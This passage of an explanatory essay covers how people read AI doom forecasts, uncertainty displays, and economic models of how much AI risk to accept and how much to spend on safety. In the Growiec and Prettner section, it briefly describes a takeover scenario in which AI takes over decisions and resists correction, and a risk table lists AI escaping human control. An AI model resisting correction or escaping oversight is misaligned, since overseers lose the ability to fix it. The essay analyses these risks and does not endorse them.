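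The result was fragile. Each group had 20 people, and 14 chose the kiss in one group and 7 in the other. If one person in each group had chosen differently, the difference would not have been statistically significant. In the Many Labs 2 project, Klein et al. repeated the experiment with 7,218 people, and 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication of the study.

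Klein et al. repeated only the first experiment in the paper. In another, people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The medians for avoiding the same chances of losing $20 were $1 and $18. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* cites several other studies that found differences between choices with and without strong feelings. So vivid outcomes may make people less sensitive to probability, but the famous experiment with the kiss is poor evidence for this.

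*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which some of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 12% among people without the training and 5% among those who had it. But both groups gave preventing extinction almost the same priority relative to issues such as healthcare and education, averaging −0.68 and −0.69 on a scale from −3 to +3, where negative numbers favor the everyday issues.

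This might mean that the probability hardly affects how much people care. Or the training may have taught people to take the size of the disaster more seriously, which made up for their lower estimates. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but say their studies can't rule out that people rely on the probabilities to some extent.

People's stated priorities also depend on whether they have to compare them. In one of the studies, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group to rank it among eight issues, on average it came behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

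In the first group that Coleman and colleagues studied, the median person put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it should be the top priority. In a group of Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%. It isn't clear from their research why people required such a high chance.

### How bad extinction seems

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. He thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because the survivors of a war that killed nearly everyone could rebuild.

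Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess by asking people to compare no catastrophe with catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of people. If only the deaths count, the step from no catastrophe to 80% is four times as large as the step from 80% to 100%. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the second step was worse. They asked this only of participants who had ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, as most had.

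| What participants considered | Found extinction uniquely bad: Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

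The zebra results help explain the low numbers in the first row. When the victims are people, participants seem to think mainly about their suffering and deaths, so a disaster that kills 80% seems almost as bad as one that kills everyone. When the victims are zebras, participants feel less for them and think more about the loss of the species. Among people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, though this group had only 28 people.

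Caring mostly about the people alive today isn't a mistake. But when a one-paragraph reminder doubles the share of people who hold a view, many of them probably hadn't thought about the long term before. The description of a wonderful future made an even bigger difference, which matters for how people read AI forecasts. In another study by Schubert and colleagues, Americans who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction as worse.

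How bad a catastrophe would be depends partly on how good the other outcomes in a forecast are. On the scale that scores the five categories at 0, 20, 40, 70 and 100, the futures without a catastrophe average 42 in the "ordinary change" forecast, 71 in the invented forecast and 95 in the "all or nothing" forecast. All three forecasts have a p(doom) of 10%, but a catastrophe would destroy more than twice as much value in the "all or nothing" forecast as in the "ordinary change" forecast.

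### Imagining the wrong shape

When a forecaster gives only a range, readers have to imagine how the probability is spread within it. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) studied this in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, using ranges for the annual rainfall of fictional towns. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites their work as evidence that people tend to assume a fairly flat distribution, in which all values are about equally likely. In other experiments, most people assumed something closer to a bell curve, and people less comfortable with numbers assumed a flatter one. In 2015, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that giving a best estimate along with the range made people more likely to imagine a bell curve.

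Readers misread a two-peaked forecast when they assume it is a bell curve or a flat distribution. For example, if a traveler is equally likely to catch the noon train or the six o'clock train, her 80% interval for her departure runs from noon to six. Given only that interval, a reader who assumes a bell curve will put the chance that she leaves between 1:30 and 4:30 at about 48%, and one who assumes a flat distribution will put it at 40%, but the chance is zero. If she also gives her mean departure time, three o'clock, she makes the mistake more likely.

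Rainfall and temperature forecasts usually have one peak, so these experiments don't directly show how people read a forecast with one peak at very bad outcomes and another at very good ones. Some related evidence comes from a 1986 study in which Michael Flannagan, Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak had people learn categories from examples. Participants learned more slowly when the examples formed several clusters than when they formed one, and at first they responded as if there were only one cluster. They seem to have expected a single peak before they saw any examples. Experience with one unusual distribution also made it easier to learn another.

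Showing people a probability curve doesn't always help. In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested several ways of displaying uncertain forecasts on people without technical training. When asked for the mean, many people picked the highest point of the curve instead. Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of things going really well. A reader who made the same mistake with his forecast would expect the good outcome and forget the bad one.

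The format of a forecast can mislead readers in opposite directions. Readers who see a two-peaked forecast summarized as a range will probably imagine many middling futures that the forecaster thinks unlikely. If they see a spread-out forecast as five categories, they may sort the categories into good and bad and forget the middling futures that the forecaster thinks likely.

### Displays that help

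People handle distributions better when they can see or build the whole thing. In 2014 Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild showed people a rapid series of numbers, then tested what they had learned. Some answered questions about the average and the range. Others drew the distribution on a screen, showing how often numbers of each size had come up, and the researchers calculated the average and range from the drawings. The people who drew were considerably more accurate. Participants had understood the distribution fairly well, but couldn't express it when asked for a percentile.

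In 2016 Matthew Kay and colleagues studied forecasts of when a bus will arrive. They drew forecasts as a small number of dots, such as 20, each standing for an equal share of the probability. People's estimates of the chance that the bus would arrive by a given time varied somewhat less with 20 dots than with a smooth curve, probably because they could count the dots.

Later experiments tested how people decide when to be at the bus stop. According to the review of uncertainty research, people made better decisions with any of several displays of uncertainty than with a single arrival time. Dots were among the best displays, though a sentence giving the probability did about as well in some cases. In another study, people combined conflicting readings from several sensors. Those who saw only single values mostly took a simple average, while those who saw dots or curves gave more weight to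 the reliable sensors. Readers comparing several AI forecasters may have the same problem if they see only a list of p(doom)s.

Another option is to animate the forecast, with each frame showing one possible outcome drawn at random from it. In 2015 Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar found that people answered questions about two or three quantities, such as how often one is larger than another, much more accurately with these animations than with ordinary charts. For most questions about one quantity, people did about equally well with either. An animated AI forecast would therefore probably be most useful if each frame showed both when transformative AI arrives and how things turn out.

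Showing people many possible outcomes at once has had mixed results. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* found that people's probability estimates were least biased overall when each outcome was drawn as a separate line, while charts that summarized the outcomes led people to overestimate probabilities. In an experiment with ice forecasts for shipping, showing many outcomes at once led people to overestimate the uncertainty.

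Publishers can't rely on people's preferences to choose a clear display. One study asked people which charts of climate forecasts they found easiest to understand, then tested their understanding, and found that the two were largely unrelated. Even with a clear display, people may not act on a small probability. In two studies of tornado warnings, maps that showed the chance of a tornado made people more likely to take protective action than an ordinary warning did where that chance was above about 50% or 60%. At lower probabilities the maps made little difference, and most estimates of p(doom) are well below 50%.

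### The invented forecast as 20 dots

Twenty dots, each standing for 5%, can show the invented forecast exactly, because all five of its probabilities are multiples of 5%. The dots form five columns, from "extremely bad" on the left to "extremely good" on the right, with two, two, three, six and seven dots. Each dot represents one of 20 equally likely futures, and only one of them will happen.

Thirteen of the 20 dots are on the good side, so a reader can count them to get a 65% chance of an outcome there. The tenth and eleventh dots from the left are both in the "good" column, so the median is there too. All 20 dots are easy to see, including the two on the far left. No dot is marked as the forecast, so readers are less likely to mistake one outcome for a prediction.

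The "all or nothing" forecast, rounded to the nearest dot, has two dots on the far left, 16 on the far right and two in between. A reader can see both peaks and the gap between them, which an 80% interval would hide.

Dots are less useful for very small probabilities. The "ordinary change" forecaster's 1% for "extremely good" is a fifth of a dot, so it doesn't appear. Showing the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI as four dots would take about 1,000 dots in total, too many for readers to count. The chart also needs a caption in plain words, so that readers don't mistake the dots for groups of people.

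## Whether the spread should change decisions

A government that used only the average of a forecast would treat two forecasts with the same average alike, even if one covered a much wider range of outcomes. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the forecasts measure and on what the government can change.

The expected value of a choice is the mean of its possible results. Suppose someone can toss a coin for a lifetime income of either $20,000 or $100,000 a year, or take $50,000 a year for certain. The toss has an expected income of $60,000, so a person who cared only about expected income would choose it. Most people would take the $50,000, and economists call them risk-averse. The usual explanation is that the first $20,000 pays for food and rent, while the last $20,000 pays for things a person could easily do without.

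Economists describe this with a utility function, a curve that shows how good each level of income is for a person and flattens as income rises. A risk-averse person maximizes expected utility instead of expected income. If utility is the logarithm of income, the coin toss is as good as a certain income of about $45,000. If utility is minus one divided by income, which flattens faster, the toss is only as good as a certain income of about $33,000.

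The scale from 0 to 100 for the value of the future already allows for this, because it scores how good an outcome is, not how rich people are in it. The invented forecast has the same expected value as a guaranteed 64. Someone might still accept a guaranteed 55 to avoid a 10% chance of zero. That would be caution about value itself, which is harder to justify than caution about money but not obviously irrational.

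### A bet on growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this reasoning to an AI that might make everyone rich and might kill everyone. An academic journal published the final version in 2024. He gives death a utility of zero and uses a standard family of curves for the living:

utility = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is yearly consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. The constant ū makes living better than dying. Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because American regulators' figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life and the average person consumes about $40,000. Utility is then 6 + log c when γ = 1, and 7 − 1/c when γ = 2.

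These two curves show what spread does to a decision. Each of the three AI projects below doubles average consumption, if extinction counts as zero:

| Project | Average consumption | Expected utility, γ = 1 | Expected utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Consumption certain to double | 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Even chance of no change or tripling | 2 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 10% extinction, otherwise 2.2 times as much | 2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

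Both people like the projects less as the spread grows. The person with γ = 2 would rather have no AI than the project that risks extinction, even though it doubles average consumption.

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he made up. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% gain then outweighs the 1% chance of losing everything. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, and the multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

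With γ = 1, the multiple is 6 + log c, which reaches ten when consumption is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is 57% higher than today's. People stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction by then. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, people would refuse to start in either case.

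The person with γ = 2 accepts so little risk because their utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. If the alternative were today's living standard forever, they would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. But Jones calculates that ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the gain from 6 to 7 anyway, so the most they would risk is one in fourteen, or 7.1%. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility here.

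### Longer lives

Jones also worked out the largest one-time risk worth taking for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and then supposed that the AI halves the death rate as well.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving a 1% yearly death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, and the chance of dying works like extra discounting. So a steady life today is worth 1/0.02 = 50 good years, and one with the lower death rate is worth 1/0.015 = 67. A 75% chance of 67 good years is worth about 50, so health alone justifies a risk of about 25%. In slides about his work, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV or a third iPhone, but that people who already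 live well could use more years to enjoy it.

The invented forecast gives an existential catastrophe a 10% chance, which is between the limits of 4.9% and 29%. But Jones assumes that everyone who survives gets the benefits, while the invented forecast gives only a 65% chance to "good" or "extremely good" futures. If we count its "bad" and "neutral" futures as no worse than having no AI, then with γ = 2 accepting the forecast's odds is about 7% worse than no AI when AI only makes people richer, and about a sixth better when AI also halves the death rate. So the decision depends on what the "good" and "extremely good" futures consist of.

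The answer also depends on who decides. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble. With γ = 2 in the year-by-year model, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to use AI for more than eleven years, accepting an 11% risk, while someone with twice the average wouldn't want to start.

The case for accepting large risks has two weaknesses. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 10% of people die, and he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the limits. His model also compares using AI now with never using it. If a few years of safety research could cut the risk from 10% to 2%, patients who died in the meantime would lose a great deal, but the rest would get the same cures with far less danger.

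### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept on humanity's behalf. For doom to happen, transformative AI has to arrive, then take over important decisions, and then either have goals that conflict with ours or resist correction when its goals turn out to be flawed. Doom could therefore come long after the takeover, for example from slowly accumulating pollution that the AI doesn't regard as a problem.

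In the main case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth to 30% a year. The planner would then accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would build the AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left. With γ = 1, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45%, and with γ = 2 it is about 0.001%.

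Jones's limit for γ = 2 is thousands of times higher, mainly because the two papers use very different values for being alive. Growiec and Prettner give life a utility of zero when a person consumes the bare minimum for survival, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. In their main case, this makes a year of life worth over 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's paper, and puts people so close to maximum utility that extra wealth hardly matters to them. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give a limit of about 9%. People don't choose dangerous jobs as though a year of life were worth millions of dollars, so their 0.28% limit is probably much too strict.

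Growiec and Prettner also estimate what the planner would pay to remove the risk if AI development can't be stopped. With γ = 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. This is more reasonable given their assumption that consumption grows by 30% a year, because people who gave up that much would be back at today's living standard in about seven years.

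They add that a few company heads and political leaders will probably make the decision, and that these people may be far more willing to gamble than the average person. If so, the public's risk aversion could be reasonable and still have no effect on what happens.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%.

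Some of the money would achieve nothing, and no amount could remove all the risk. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The first dollar buys roughly $3 worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1%, the first dollar would buy about 30 cents' worth, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

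Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that he can't say what the right number is, but that it is far more than anyone spends now. He thinks it is at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

The best amount to spend is zero in a third of the simulations, but this is weaker evidence for doing nothing than it seems. In each simulation, the people deciding know how large the risk is and how well spending works. Real governments know neither and have to choose one amount. A good chance that the money would be very useful justifies spending some of it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

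This calculation depends very little on the good end of a forecast, because Jones's main case leaves out the benefits of AI and the value of future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population nearly doubles the best amount to spend, to 29.5% of GDP. The "ordinary change" and "all or nothing" forecasters both put p(doom) at 10%, so in his main case they should spend the same. If they also counted the future that a catastrophe would destroy, the "all or nothing" forecaster should spend more.

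### Five points off the bad end

Suppose a safety program could move 5 percentage points of the invented forecast out of "extremely bad". If those points spread over the other four categories in proportion to their probabilities, the average value of their new categories would be 71, and the program would add 0.05 × 71 = 3.6 to the mean. Moving 5 points from "good" to "extremely good" would add only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Matching the safety program would require moving about 12 points from "good" to "extremely good".

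The result depends on which outcomes gain the probability removed from catastrophe. If it all goes to "bad" futures, the program adds 0.05 × 20 = 1, less than the small improvement at the top. Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome would still favor the program. The scale also matters, since with scores of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 100, preventing 5 percentage points of catastrophe adds about 2, while moving 5 points from "good" to "extremely good" adds 4.75.

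We can also put the comparison in money. At $100,000 a point, 5 points are worth $500,000 to each American. The average American consumes $56,000 a year and, at 40, might live another 40 years. For better living standards to be worth as much, consumption would have to be about a third higher for all 40 years in every future on the good side. People in those futures would probably be rich already, so extra money would mean less to them and the increase would have to be larger. But the $10 million figure comes from small everyday dangers and may not hold for a risk as large as 5%.

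An average alone can't settle what to do. The forecast without catastrophe also has a mean of 64, but a program that prevents catastrophe adds nothing to it. Anyone deciding purely by expected value would consider the two futures equally good, but would pay for the safety program only in the one where catastrophe is possible.

### Hedging across arrival dates

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive raise the same problem. Ord's median is 2038, but unlike someone certain of that year, he can't ignore the possibility that it will arrive in the next few years. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, though he thinks a later date is more likely.

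In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because humanity would be least prepared then. Suppose a foundation gives early arrival a 20% chance, and each doubling of a budget does the same amount of extra good. If money is equally useful in both cases, the foundation should put 20% of its budget into early arrival. If money for early arrival does three times as much good, because so few others are working on it, the weights become 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the share rises to 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%.

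Ord thinks governments and universities should hedge more than they do, but that people who already work on AI safety may have gone past hedging and be betting that transformative AI will arrive early. Founding a research field, training students or building an organization takes years to have an effect. He once thought there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he sees only a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive that soon, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that when the option that would otherwise be a person's best takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best about half the time.

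Plans for late arrival also have to suit a different world. Ord notes that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, double-digit unemployment and a Chinese chip industry that export controls helped create. He would therefore spend less time on approaches that depend on who runs particular companies or governments today, and avoid statements that will look foolish if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

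Some people in AI safety reply that most of their colleagues should focus on short timelines anyway. Few people are working on the problem now, so each one counts for more. Planning is also easier for a world that looks like today's, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous. People can switch to longer projects if AI turns out to be slow, but they can't go back and do the urgent work if it arrives early. This argument is persuasive to someone who thinks AI will probably automate AI research within five years, but less so to someone with Ord's forecast. A movement can't be built in a hurry at the end, and companies may use short timelines as a reason to race.

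Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, finds the arguments for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, which for Ord would be in the early 2030s. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and adds that people with identical forecasts should do different things, with employees of leading AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones. This division of work seems the best answer to both sides, because a community can cover the whole distribution even if each member works on only part of it.

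### Remedies that work against each other

Funders can split money between preparing for early and late arrival of advanced AI, but some precautions against one disaster make another more likely. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses this in an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. If the main danger is terrorists using AI to design a virus, governments have a reason to restrict the best models to people they trust. If the main danger is a small group using AI to seize power, governments have a reason to spread those models widely and make AI companies' work more transparent.

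Suppose two forecasters, Cara and Dev, both have a p(doom) of 10%. Suppose also that tighter control would halve the risk of misuse and double the risk of a power grab, that wider access would do the reverse, and that neither would affect the risk of AI escaping human control.

| | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | 6% | 2% |
| AI escapes human control | 2% | 2% |
| A small group seizes power | 2% | 6% |
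| p(doom) now | 10% | 10% |
| p(doom) with tighter control | 9% | 15% |
| p(doom) with wider access | 15% | 9% |

Each would regard the other's policy as a disaster.

In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, so he favors getting strong models to hospitals, city halls and other places that can't afford security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees restrictions on what models will answer mainly as a way to allow time for better defenses. Against power grabs, he wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have AI good enough to monitor the government. He works for a company that sells access to AI, so his arguments for wide access deserve some scrutiny, though he also argues for strong monitoring of users.

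He thinks a single disaster is less likely than several smaller problems that make one another worse. In one of his examples, restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe help cause one. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack. The government panics and keeps the best models for itself and the companies' own research. China responds with a secret program, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

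Some measures avoid the conflict. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to build a virus and gives nobody new political power. If screening halved the risk of misuse, p(doom) would fall to 7% for Cara and 9% for Dev. Barak also recommends alignment research and laws against AI surveillance. These measures are easy to agree on, like RAND's plans that do acceptably in every scenario, but they may not be enough.

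A pause in AI development is harder to classify. Barak's favorite argument for a pause is that safety research could catch up. But if companies stopped training new models and kept selling the old ones, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from new rivals, and inspectors with enough access to enforce it could become dangerously powerful. He still wants governments to study how to verify a pause. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, combines tight control with full transparency about research and broad access to AI.
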